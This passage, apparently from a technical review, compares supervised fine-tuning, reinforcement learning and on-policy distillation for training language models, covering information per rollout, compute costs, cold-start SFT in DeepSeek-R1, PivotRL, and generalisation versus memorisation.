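| Training of Qwen3.5-2B | Misspelled words copied correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| SFT | 37.6% |
| GRPO | 51.5% |
| GRPO with a fixed teacher weight | 55.5% |
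| GRPO with a weight that declines steadily over time | 56.9% |
| GRPO with distillation only on low-scoring responses | 57.8% |
| GAD-RL | 59.9% |

The benefit of the fixed weight depended on its value and on the student model. Only one of the four values tested beat GRPO alone. With a second student, Qwen3-VL-2B, that value lowered the result from 52.6% to 41.7%, whereas GAD-RL raised it to 56.4%.

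Neither the GAD-RL experiments nor the main Distilled RL comparison includes a run of OPD followed by RL. This is a serious gap after the correction to the SFT baselines, because a staged recipe also withdraws the teacher. The schedule with a steadily declining weight is the closest to a staged recipe, and GAD-RL beat it by three points.

*Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) removes the teacher completely partway through training on agent tasks. RL then kept improving the student until it passed the teacher in all three test environments, whereas a student trained with the teacher throughout stayed near the teacher's level.

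## How much each signal teaches, and at what cost

On-policy distillation often reaches a given score in far fewer updates than RL. The usual explanation is that a pass-or-fail reward carries very little information, while a teacher model gives feedback on every token.

### Bits per rollout

Information theory measures a result by how much uncertainty it removes. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded supplies, on average,

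$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The most this can be is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely.

| Success rate | Average bits per rollout | Rollouts needed per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 12 |

When a model succeeds 1% of the time, a success is very informative, but 99 rollouts in 100 only confirm the failure the developer already expected. The formula doesn't include the rollout's length, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens supplies no more information than one of 100. But in SFT and OPD, the number of targets or grades grows with the length. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that when episodes run to thousands of tokens, a model absorbs about 1,000 times less information per token in RL than in supervised learning.

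The article uses this argument to predict how many parameters RL needs to change. In one run, Llama-3.1-8B trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. The smallest LoRA adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, which should be more than enough to store that information. As predicted, RL that trained only this adapter did as well as RL on the whole model. In SFT, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded what they could store.

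According to *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026), NVIDIA's main RL stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a much larger run, took 178 steps and used about 1.46 million rollouts. If every reward had been pass or fail, the rewards would have carried at most about 1.46 million bits in total, or about 180 kilobytes.

The adapter experiment fits the argument but doesn't prove it. A small adapter would also be enough if RL only had to make a simple change to the model, however much information the rewards contained.

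### Why more grades don't teach proportionally more

These counts are upper limits, and training may use much less. At a success rate of 10%, every rollout fails in about 43% of groups of eight. Such a group suggests that the problem is hard, but GRPO does not use that information. Text also contains less information than its length suggests, because tokens that the student already expects add very little.

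A model can be trained on many grades that contain little information from outside it. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the model acts as its own teacher. As teacher, it is also told whether the attempt passed, and it turns that one bit into a grade for every token. Everything else in the grades comes from what the model already knew, but they can still help it locate its mistake.

The grades within a response are also partly redundant. In *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation*, Yao, Dou and Liu (2026) sampled 64 responses from R1-Distill-1.5B to a single mathematics problem and kept them fixed. They then trained the model on JustRL-1.5B's grades for the opening of each response, varying the length of that opening from 128 to 7,168 tokens. Using grades beyond the first 1,024 tokens brought little further improvement on competition problems.

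The later grades still had some use. The group split the first 4,096 tokens into four equal blocks and trained on one block at a time. Training on a block closed about 92% of the gap between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities there, and 47% to 70% of the gap on each of the other three blocks. The student therefore learned much of the same thing from each block. Yao and colleagues used this overlap to save computation by drawing a random length limit for each batch, usually a short one. Mathematics accuracy was slightly higher than with full-length rollouts, and each update took about 45% as much computation.

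A grade can also be wrong, as Armandpour and colleagues measured, or have far too much weight. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) note that a token's advantage is +2.3 whether the student and teacher give it probabilities of 0.08 and 0.8 or 0.0001 and 0.001. When they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student only on the 10% of tokens with the largest grades, it scored 25.6% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. About a fifth of these tokens had a probability of 1% or less under both models, but they made up half of the total weight. Replacing them with the tokens that had the next-largest grades raised the score to 38.4%.

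The same student scored 30.2% when trained on every token and 38.4% when trained on a random 80% of them. The group's explanation is that a small student can't absorb so many noisy signals. But a random subset has the same average gradient as the full set, so the cause may instead be how the subset's extra noise affects the optimiser.

A bit of information about whether an attempt succeeded may also be more useful than a bit about its wording. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reward bits all concern the task, while most of the information in a text concerns word choices that don't affect the result. It cites as evidence that RL can bring strong gains in as few as ten steps, and that SFT on a model's own successful attempts works less well than RL. The second point is weak evidence because the only outside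 information in those attempts is which ones passed, and RL receives that too.

*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) reports a more direct test on code-repair tasks. A teacher's grades for individual tokens couldn't replace scores for whole steps, according to the paper, because the grades were spread over many tokens that didn't matter.

### The measured savings

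The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains the best-known comparison of RL and OPD. Both runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, already trained with off-policy distillation, and used only math and code prompts.

| | Start | After RL | After OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8% | 55.5% | 65.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
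| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | | 17,920 | 1,800 |

OPD did better than RL on every benchmark in a tenth of the GPU hours. But the RL student had to discover better solutions itself, while the OPD student learned from Qwen teachers with 32 and 235 billion parameters, which already scored 81.4% and 85.7% on AIME 2024. OPD's 1,800 GPU hours don't include training these teachers.

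Thinking Machines compared OPD with more SFT for an 8-billion-parameter student that had reached 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 OPD steps raised its score to 70%. Reaching 70% with SFT alone would have taken an estimated 2 million prompts. The table gives the compute needed for each route from 60% to 70% in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation.

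| | Teacher FLOPs | Student FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| More SFT (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| OPD | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

If the SFT data is already published, SFT takes only the student's 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and OPD takes about a ninth of that. If the developer has to generate the data, OPD takes about a thirtieth of the compute that SFT does.

Nobody ran SFT on 2 million prompts. The estimate of its compute extends the trend from the first 400,000 prompts, which a better dataset could change. Thinking Machines itself cites another 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reached 86% through distillation from a newer DeepSeek model, with an unpublished number of prompts. However, the table overstates OPD's compute by assuming a 32-billion-parameter teacher, when the actual teacher had 8 billion. Using the smaller teacher's compute would raise the factor of 9 to about 15.

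OPD takes more computation per prompt than SFT, so the student has to learn more from each one. In *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026), OPD on 30,700 questions, with four student responses to each, took about as much computation as SFT on 192,000 finished responses.

Another Thinking Machines experiment removes the differences in model size and starting point. The company trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70. Thinking Machines estimates that OPD used 50 to 100 times less compute, because it also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches.

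It then repeated the distillation with a single prompt, a calculus problem about a limit. After 20 steps of 256 rollouts each, the student roughly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. RL on one repeated prompt often leads a model to memorise the answer, but OPD trains it on how the teacher reasons at thousands of different prefixes. The result is consistent with the overlap that Yao and colleagues found. The student apparently needed a general way of working, which it could learn from one problem.

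### Who pays for the teacher

None of these ratios includes the cost of training the teacher. If one teacher serves N students, the full cost of each student is

$$C = C_{\text{student}} + C_{\text{grading}} + \frac{C_{\text{teacher}}}{N}$$

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which studies distillation during pre-training, distinguishes cases by which of the last two terms add to the developer's compute. In the best case, the compute for training the teacher and generating its outputs has already been spent. In the worst case, the developer trains a teacher and uses it for only one student.

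Qwen was close to the best case for justifying the cost of training a teacher, because it used its teachers for six smaller models and the teachers were themselves products. A developer who downloads an open-weight teacher also pays nothing for its training.

*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) reports figures for a case near the other extreme. The student, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, had to write complete programs for 172 difficult competition problems, with partial credit. Ma first trained a copy of the student with RL to make a teacher, then distilled the teacher back into the original student.

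| | Training tokens | GPU hours | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | | 7.10 |
| RL, to make the teacher | 747 million | about 1,243 | 14.65 |
| RL, stopped early | about 42 million | | 10.17 |
| OPD from the finished teacher | 35 million | about 57 | 14.03 |

With similar numbers of training tokens, OPD did clearly better than RL. But the whole process took about 1,300 GPU hours and produced a student slightly worse than the teacher Ma already had. Distillation would save GPU time if more students shared the teacher. Training two students would take about 1,357 GPU hours with a shared teacher and 2,486 with separate RL runs. For six students, the totals would be about 1,585 and 7,458.

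That calculation assumes that every student learns equally well from the shared teacher, and Ma's other runs cast doubt on this. Two existing Qwen models scored 35.0 and 30.4 on the same problems, far above the RL-trained teacher, but when either of them graded the student, the student's score fell below 4. The RL-trained teacher did work, but training it took about 22 times as much compute as distilling it into a student. SFT on the 35.0 model's solutions before OPD prevented the collapse, but three runs then reached only 6.8 to 8.9. Qwen's own students gained much more from existing teachers after SFT, so existing teachers don't always work this poorly.

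Grading usually adds little to the total compute, but Wang and colleagues found that rollout length had a large effect on it. In *BAS-OPD* (2026), a study of models that process images, having the teacher score only 16% of the usual tokens shortened a training step by just 10%. Most of the remaining time goes into generating text and moving data.

GRPO also needs several rollouts per prompt, so a comparison at equal numbers of steps often gives it more compute. *Muted Distillation* (2026) notes that its GRPO runs used eight times the rollout compute per step of its distillation runs. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a GRPO step with eight rollouts per prompt took about 890 seconds, while an OPD step took 160 seconds at first and 560 later, as the student's responses grew longer. But OPD isn't always faster. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*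 (2026), the OPD runs averaged about 16 hours and the RL runs about 14.

In off-policy distillation, a developer can store a teacher's text and probabilities once and use them to train any number of students with the same tokenizer. OPD doesn't allow this reuse, because each student generates new text that the teacher has to score.

The teacher's own RL run can supply the stored text. Tiwari and colleagues cite an estimate that generating rollouts took 87% of the energy used in post-training specific to OLMo 3 32B Think, an open reasoning model. Developers usually discard the rollouts and run the finished teacher again to generate SFT data. Tiwari and colleagues instead kept them, trained students with SFT on problems the teacher had always solved, and then used DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers to the other problems. On average, this matched the usual method in mathematics and coding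 without generating another 76 million tokens.

### Finding a strategy and copying it

Thinking Machines explains its results by distinguishing search from learning. In RL, most of the compute goes into generating attempts and finding which ones work. A model may try many intermediate strategies before it reaches a good one, and OPD can train a student directly on that final strategy.

For the model distilled back into its own base, the rewards from the RL run were the teacher's only source of new information about correct answers. The teacher's token grades couldn't contain more of that information than the rewards had supplied, but they delivered it to the student much faster. The factor of 7 to 10 therefore compares the work of copying a strategy with the work of finding it, which still has to be done first.

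Searching with a smaller model can reduce the total compute, because its rollouts take less. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) transferred the result of RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to R1-Distill-7B. Ordinary OPD lowered the larger model's AIME 2024 score from 56.7% to about 50%, because the small teacher scored only 51.3%. They therefore rewarded tokens that RL had made more likely in the small model, the same idea as in Delta-OPD, and the larger model's score rose to 63.1%.

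They also compared the whole process, RL on the small model followed by the transfer, with RL applied directly to the 7-billion-parameter model for the same number of RL steps. The whole process gave higher accuracy and used less compute. Of the comparisons here, this comes closest to a fair test of total compute, because it counts the search in both routes. But it matches RL steps rather than compute, so it doesn't show which route would do better if the direct run continued for longer.

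The same paper reports a more dramatic figure, which excludes the RL that produced the small teacher. The transfer raised Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3% to 58.3% on AIME 2024 in about four hours on eight GPUs, or about 32 GPU hours. Another project needed at least a week on 32 GPUs, or more than 5,000 GPU hours, to get a comparable result with direct RL.

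## Why supervised stages usually come before reinforcement learning

Most developers of reasoning models run SFT first and RL second. The usual argument is that RL can only reinforce successes the model already produces, and that a model without SFT produces too few of them on hard tasks. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) cites three influential reports with conflicting positions: that an initial supervised stage is necessary, that too much SFT may constrain the later RL, and that RL does better with no SFT at all.

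### Three problems called "sparse reward"

Researchers use "sparse reward" for three different problems. Suppose an agent has to repair a bug in a software project. If it gets only one score, at the end, the developer can't tell from a zero which of its 100 commands was wrong. If it repairs the bug once in a thousand attempts, almost every score is zero. And if each attempt takes an hour of computer time, or an engineer has to review the result, the developer can run only a few attempts.

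Scoring individual steps gives RL more detailed feedback than a single final score, and faster test environments shorten each attempt. A supervised stage before RL mainly addresses a different problem by making successful attempts more common. RL still gets one score per attempt, but that can be enough as long as some attempts succeed.

### How often a group of rollouts teaches anything

A GRPO group gives a signal only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each of G rollouts succeeds with probability p, the chance of such a mixed group is

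$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

For groups of 16, this gives:

| Success rate | Mixed groups | Rollouts generated per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 1,010 |
| 1% | 15% | 108 |
| 10% | 81% | 20 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 16 |
| 99% | 15% | 108 |

Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% therefore cuts the rollouts needed for each useful group (one with both successes and failures) by a factor of about 50. Using larger groups doesn't achieve this. At a 0.1% success rate, 6.2% of groups of 64 are useful, so getting one still takes about 1,030 rollouts on average.

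The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and a dataset's average success rate can mislead in both directions. In *RL Starts before RL*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from Qwen3-8B to 1,024 prompts from an RL training set, and 18.4% were correct. If every prompt had that success rate, 80% of groups of eight would contain both correct and incorrect answers. The estimated share was only 54%, because the model nearly always failed on some prompts and nearly always succeeded on others. Conversely, a dataset with an average near zero may contain a few prompts the model can learn from, and what it learns from them may help with the rest.

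### Learning without SFT: R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) provides the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning does not require a supervised stage first. DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, and called the result R1-Zero. It skipped SFT because it suspected that imitating human-written solutions, which often leave out the reflection and checking that lead to an answer, would limit what the model could discover.

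A short template instructed the model to reason before answering, and programs rewarded correct answers and the right format. The model wrote 16 rollouts per question, each limited to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts in total. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. The responses also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although no demonstrations had taught it to.

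But the model started with a success rate of 15.6%, so if all the problems were equally hard, 93% of groups of 16 would contain both correct and incorrect answers at the start. The model had also already done a great deal of imitation in pre-training, which uses the same loss as SFT. DeepSeek says the pre-training data contained many reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero shows that RL can work without a separate SFT stage when pre-training has already made success fairly common.

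In DeepSeek's earlier trials, RL without a prior supervised stage brought no meaningful improvement on AIME for a 7-billion-parameter model or a 16-billion-parameter one. The models' responses became repetitive as they grew longer. Size may not fully explain these results, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, later scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after RL, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

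Models can start with lower success rates on agent tasks than in competition mathematics, so the case for a supervised stage is stronger there. In *PivotRL* (2026), a paper by researchers at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model started at 5.4% on Terminal-Bench and 2.5% on BrowseComp.

### What the cold start in R1 changed

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. The model was also weak at following instructions and at general writing. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, starting with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, a stage it called a "cold start".

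To build the cold-start data, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions to each problem and kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says the cold start was meant to avoid instability early in RL, but *DeepSeek-R1* calls the motive "primarily product-driven", since users preferred reasoning that read like a person's thoughts.

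The scores at each stage fit the product explanation better.

| Model | Latest training stage | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (user preference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on the base model | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Cold-start SFT on the base model | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
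| R1 | RL on reasoning and preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

With the cold start, RL began from a score of 59.0% on AIME instead of 15.6%. Yet after the first RL stage, the model still scored 3.9 points below R1-Zero. On CNMO 2024, a Chinese mathematics competition, even the finished R1 scored 78.8% to R1-Zero's 88.1%. The cold start may not explain the whole gap, because R1's RL also rewarded keeping to one language, which DeepSeek found slightly lowered performance. The cold start most clearly improved instruction following, where the score rose by 25 points.

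### When each attempt is expensive

A low success rate matters more when attempts are long. Suppose an agent calls the model 50 times per attempt, and attempts are sampled in groups of 16. At a success rate of 1%, it takes about 5,400 calls on average to get one group with both successes and failures. At 10%, it takes about 1,000.

Grading can also be slow. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, compared with 42.0% for the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. SFT avoids this delay during training because the finished trajectories already contain the results of every command.

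RL on software tasks has become more practical since DeepSeek-R1. NVIDIA and the Qwen Team have both used it to train models on software repair, running many sandboxes in parallel. Better infrastructure makes attempts easier to run, but an agent that never succeeds still gets no useful reward signal.

### Who writes the demonstrations?

When good demonstrations exist, imitation can raise a model's success rate with far less compute than RL. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that DeepSeek trained with RL for more than 10,000 steps reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size, trained only with SFT on the 800,000 examples from R1's own training, reached 72.6%. As with OPD, this comparison leaves out the compute used for the teacher.

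SFT also requires a person or model that can already do the task. R1's cold start needed correct solutions, which R1-Zero had found through RL. If neither people nor existing models can solve a problem, there are no demonstrations to train on, and the first solution has to come from search.

Some demonstrations also go out of date. *OPDSearch+* (Ye, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that answer questions with a search engine. A recorded search contains the passages that one engine returned from one version of its documents, so a developer can't simply reuse it with another engine.

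Imitation doesn't always raise the success rate. In *PivotRL*, SFT on expert web searches lowered the BrowseComp score from 2.5% to 1.5%. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, found a similar problem in mid-training, which uses the same loss. A billion tokens of mathematical web text improved Llama-3.2-3B on two mathematics benchmarks but substantially harmed Qwen3-1.7B-Base on both. They suspect that Qwen3, the stronger model, had more ability to lose when the text conflicted with its existing way of reasoning.

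### A better SFT score can be a worse starting point

Developers often choose the SFT model with the best benchmark score as the starting point for RL, which a different team sometimes runs. Because that score is an average, it can obscure whether the model's outputs still vary enough for RL to find better ones.

Suppose model A always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B solves every problem 20% of the time. Model A has the better score, but none of its groups mix correct and incorrect answers, so GRPO can't improve it on these problems. With 16 rollouts per prompt, 97% of model B's groups are mixed. The difference shows up in pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. At k = 16, model A scores 30% and model B scores 97%.

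Real models are less extreme, but Kang and colleagues found the same kind of reversal after training hundreds of models with more than a million GPU hours. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after RL. Training for eight passes over the same SFT data instead of two gave higher scores before RL but lower scores after it. Training on the shortest examples also raised SFT scores quickly, but RL then improved the model less.

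The effect depended on the model. For Mistral-NeMo-12B, more SFT examples improved results both before and after RL. For Qwen3-4B-Base, more examples raised the SFT score but left the final result unchanged, and more passes over the same examples lowered it. Qwen3 may already have learned much of what the examples taught.

Less SFT isn't always better, though. In most of these experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. Pass@k at a large k predicted the final result better than the SFT score did, and so did the loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rises when a model overfits.

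*TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes SFT to prepare a model for RL. It records the starting model's loss on every example. During training, it drops from each batch the examples whose loss has fallen furthest since the start and trains on the rest. If one example's loss has fallen from 2.0 to 0.5 and another's from 2.0 to 1.8, the update uses only the second. This stops the model from putting ever more probability on responses it can already produce, at the expense of other useful ones.

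The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on MBPP+, a test of writing short Python programs. The first figure in each pair is for ordinary SFT and the second is for TailSFT.

| SFT data | Pass@1 before RL | Pass@16 before RL | Pass@1 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | 53.0 / 51.4 | 74.7 / 78.8 | 69.6 / 73.5 |
| Magicoder | 55.4 / 54.6 | 75.3 / 78.7 | 70.5 / 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | 58.3 / 55.8 | 81.2 / 82.4 | 74.7 / 76.3 |

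In all three cases, TailSFT had the lower pass@1 before RL and the higher one afterwards. On two mathematics benchmarks, it was slightly ahead before RL and gained 1.2 and 2.6 points after it. The improvements are modest and come from a single model, but the method takes little more compute than ordinary SFT.

### Easier tasks and partial solutions

A developer can also make successes more common by changing the task. Jiang and colleagues describe methods that keep choosing prompts of intermediate difficulty as the model improves. These methods need no demonstrations, but they work only if the model learns something from the easier problems that it needs for the hard ones.

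Giving the student part of the solution makes a hard problem easier. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the student gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole proof about once in 1,000 attempts, so fewer than 2% of groups of 16 attempts contain both correct and incorrect proofs. If the prompt includes the first seven steps, the student succeeds 12.5% of the time and 88% of groups contain both.

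Once the student has mastered the last three steps, the developer can remove another step from the hint. The student then has about a 50% chance of success at each new stage, whereas without hints it would need about 1,000 attempts to produce its first complete proof. This helps explain the exponential saving in samples claimed for UFT, one such method, which starts solutions with expert steps and lets the student write the rest.

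Other methods in the survey use the expert's steps differently. BREAD branches the student's rollouts from points in an expert solution. Prefix sampling trains on the expert's opening with the SFT loss and on the student's continuation with RL. SRL gives no hint but rewards each of the student's steps by how closely it matches the expert's, so even a failed attempt can earn some reward. All four methods still need expert solutions, and SRL may penalise a student for solving the problem correctly in a different way.

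### RL on single turns of expert trajectories

*PivotRL* applies the idea of partial solutions to agents. It prepares and trains the model as follows:

1. It cuts each expert trajectory at every turn where the agent acts.
2. At each turn, the starting model proposes several actions and a checker grades them. The method keeps only turns with mixed results and a low success rate, which it calls pivots.
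3. During RL, the model proposes a group of actions at a pivot, the checker grades them, and GRPO updates the model. The agent doesn't have to finish the task.

This method addresses all three problems called sparse reward. It limits each attempt to one turn, keeps only turns that gave mixed results, and scores every turn separately.

The choice of turns matters because RL learns nothing from a turn where the proposed actions all succeed or all fail, which happened at 71% of randomly chosen turns. The checker matters too, since two different commands can do the same job. On τ²-Bench, where an agent uses tools while talking to a customer, SFT scored 58.4%, while RL on random turns scored 57.3% when it rewarded only exact copies of the expert's action. Accepting equivalent actions raised the RL score to 59.7%, and training only on pivots raised it to 63.8%.

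| Benchmark | Starting model | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 44.4 | 58.4 | 63.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 5.4 | 13.8 | 20.0 |
| BrowseComp | 2.5 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 19.1 | 37.4 | 32.7 |

SFT and PivotRL used the same expert trajectories, and PivotRL did better on everything except software repair. SFT may have done better there because it copies whole trajectories, whereas a single action can look acceptable without advancing the repair. PivotRL reached the same accuracy as RL run on complete software tasks, with about a quarter as many turns and in less than a fifth of the time.

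Like SFT, though, PivotRL gives the agent no practice at recovering from its own earlier mistakes.

### OPD before RL

On-policy distillation can also prepare a model for RL. Ye and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to use a search engine. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no special training for search. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers on three benchmarks of simple questions and on four that require combining several facts.

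| Training | Simple questions | Several facts | All seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 51.4% | 23.1% | 35.2% |
| SFT | 41.6% | 25.6% | 32.6% |
| SFT, then RL | 50.5% | 35.4% | 41.9% |
| OPD | 44.3% | 30.8% | 36.6% |
| OPD and RL together | 44.4% | 30.8% | 36.6% |
| OPD, then RL | 52.0% | 38.1% | 44.0% |

Training the student with SFT or OPD before RL made almost no difference on simple questions. On questions that combine several facts, SFT raised the final score by 12 points and OPD by 15. The student needs to split such a question into several searches, and with RL alone it apparently didn't do this often enough for RL to reinforce the strategy. OPD followed by RL also took the student past its teacher, which scored 39.9% overall. Running OPD and RL at the same time was no better than OPD alone.

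Dong and colleagues found a larger average advantage for on-policy distillation across eight text benchmarks, with Qwen3-8B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher.

| Preparation | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 51.9 |
| SFT on the teacher's correct answers | 37.8 | 47.5 |
| OPD | 37.0 | 59.2 |

Here SFT gave the best score before RL but the worst after it, whereas in the search experiment SFT helped RL. The starting models probably explain the difference. Ye and colleagues began with a base model that had much to learn about search. Qwen3-8B appears to be Qwen's finished release, which had already been through distillation, so further SFT could add less and disrupt more of what the model had already learned.

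Pass@k doesn't explain the benefit of OPD. Before RL, the unprepared student solved 80.4% of the prompts at least once in 64 attempts and the OPD student 80.0%. Their shares of mixed groups were also nearly equal, yet after RL they were 7.3 points apart. The preparation did change how probability was distributed across tokens. At words that often mark a step in reasoning, the SFT student's entropy was 0.24, compared with 0.97 for the unprepared student and 1.05 for the OPD student. The OPD student also matched the teacher's probabilities for alternative tokens more closely. Dong and colleagues suggest that OPD shifts probability towards better lines of reasoning while keeping others available to explore during RL, but they didn't test this directly.

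The direction of the KL divergence also mattered. In a separate experiment with models that process images, OPD with reverse KL scored slightly higher than OPD with forward KL before RL (60.7 against 60.2), but forward KL scored higher afterwards (64.9 against 63.0). Ye and colleagues also preferred forward KL, after three of their four alternatives based on reverse KL broke down during training. But they used the same settings for every loss, and say that tuning might have prevented some of the failures.

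## Generalisation, forgetting and the limits set by teacher or base model

A model's score on its training task doesn't show how well it will handle a changed version of that task or which older skills it has lost. Many researchers expect RL to generalise better and forget less than SFT, but the evidence for less forgetting is stronger.

### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks and then tested it with changed rules. In GeneralPoints, the model combines the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt gives the values each time. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets, choosing moves such as "north" and "east" in training and "left" and "right"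 in the test.

They also changed the images, testing on red cards after training on black ones, and on other cities after training on New York. Starting from the same SFT checkpoint, they trained further with either SFT or RL, using equal compute.

| Change at test time | Start | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
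| Names of moves, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Names of moves, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved every result and SFT lowered every one, but RL's gains on the new card values were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. On the text version, RL gained 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one. Without SFT, every RL run failed because the base model rambled so much that the checker couldn't find an answer to reward. RL also couldn't restore generalisation to a checkpoint that had been through too much SFT.

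Using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the SFT failure to training prompts that never changed (*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*). The moves in the Sokoban training prompts were always "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the researchers renamed them 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the test prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 98% to zero.

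The group then built a test whose prompt specified the new names but whose scoring accepted only the old ones, and Qwen scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that had been the same in every training example. The models followed renamed instructions early in SFT but lost this ability as training continued.

The remedy was to name the moves with random words in each training example and define those words in the prompt. Harder puzzles also required demonstrations with written reasoning.

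| Training of Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban | Original puzzle | Renamed moves (three versions) | Larger board, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, fixed prompts, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT, varied prompts, answers only | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT, fixed prompts, reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| SFT, varied prompts, reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

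The RL baseline is weak because it gave full reward only to moves that matched the expert's, even when another move was just as good. On a five-card version of the card game, Llama-3.1-8B reached 37% with RL, compared with 23% with the best SFT recipe. The demonstrations with reasoning also came from a Qwen3 model that had been trained with RL on these tasks.

SFT and RL can also differ in how much data they train on. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem matched RL in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. However, RL had trained on eight rollouts per problem. Training SFT on as many correct responses as RL had produced, about 39,000, closed most of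 the gap. Adding about 98,000 wrong responses, to match RL's total, closed the rest, perhaps because many of the steps in wrong responses are sound.

Hou and colleagues argue that more data helps because small datasets contain few examples of rare solution methods. They prove a version of this for a one-layer transformer and questions that each have a large number K of correct methods. SFT generalises to methods that make up at least 1/log K of the data, but it is right at most half the time on methods that make up less than 1/K. RL learns all K methods equally well. For K = 100, these thresholds would be about 22% and 1%.

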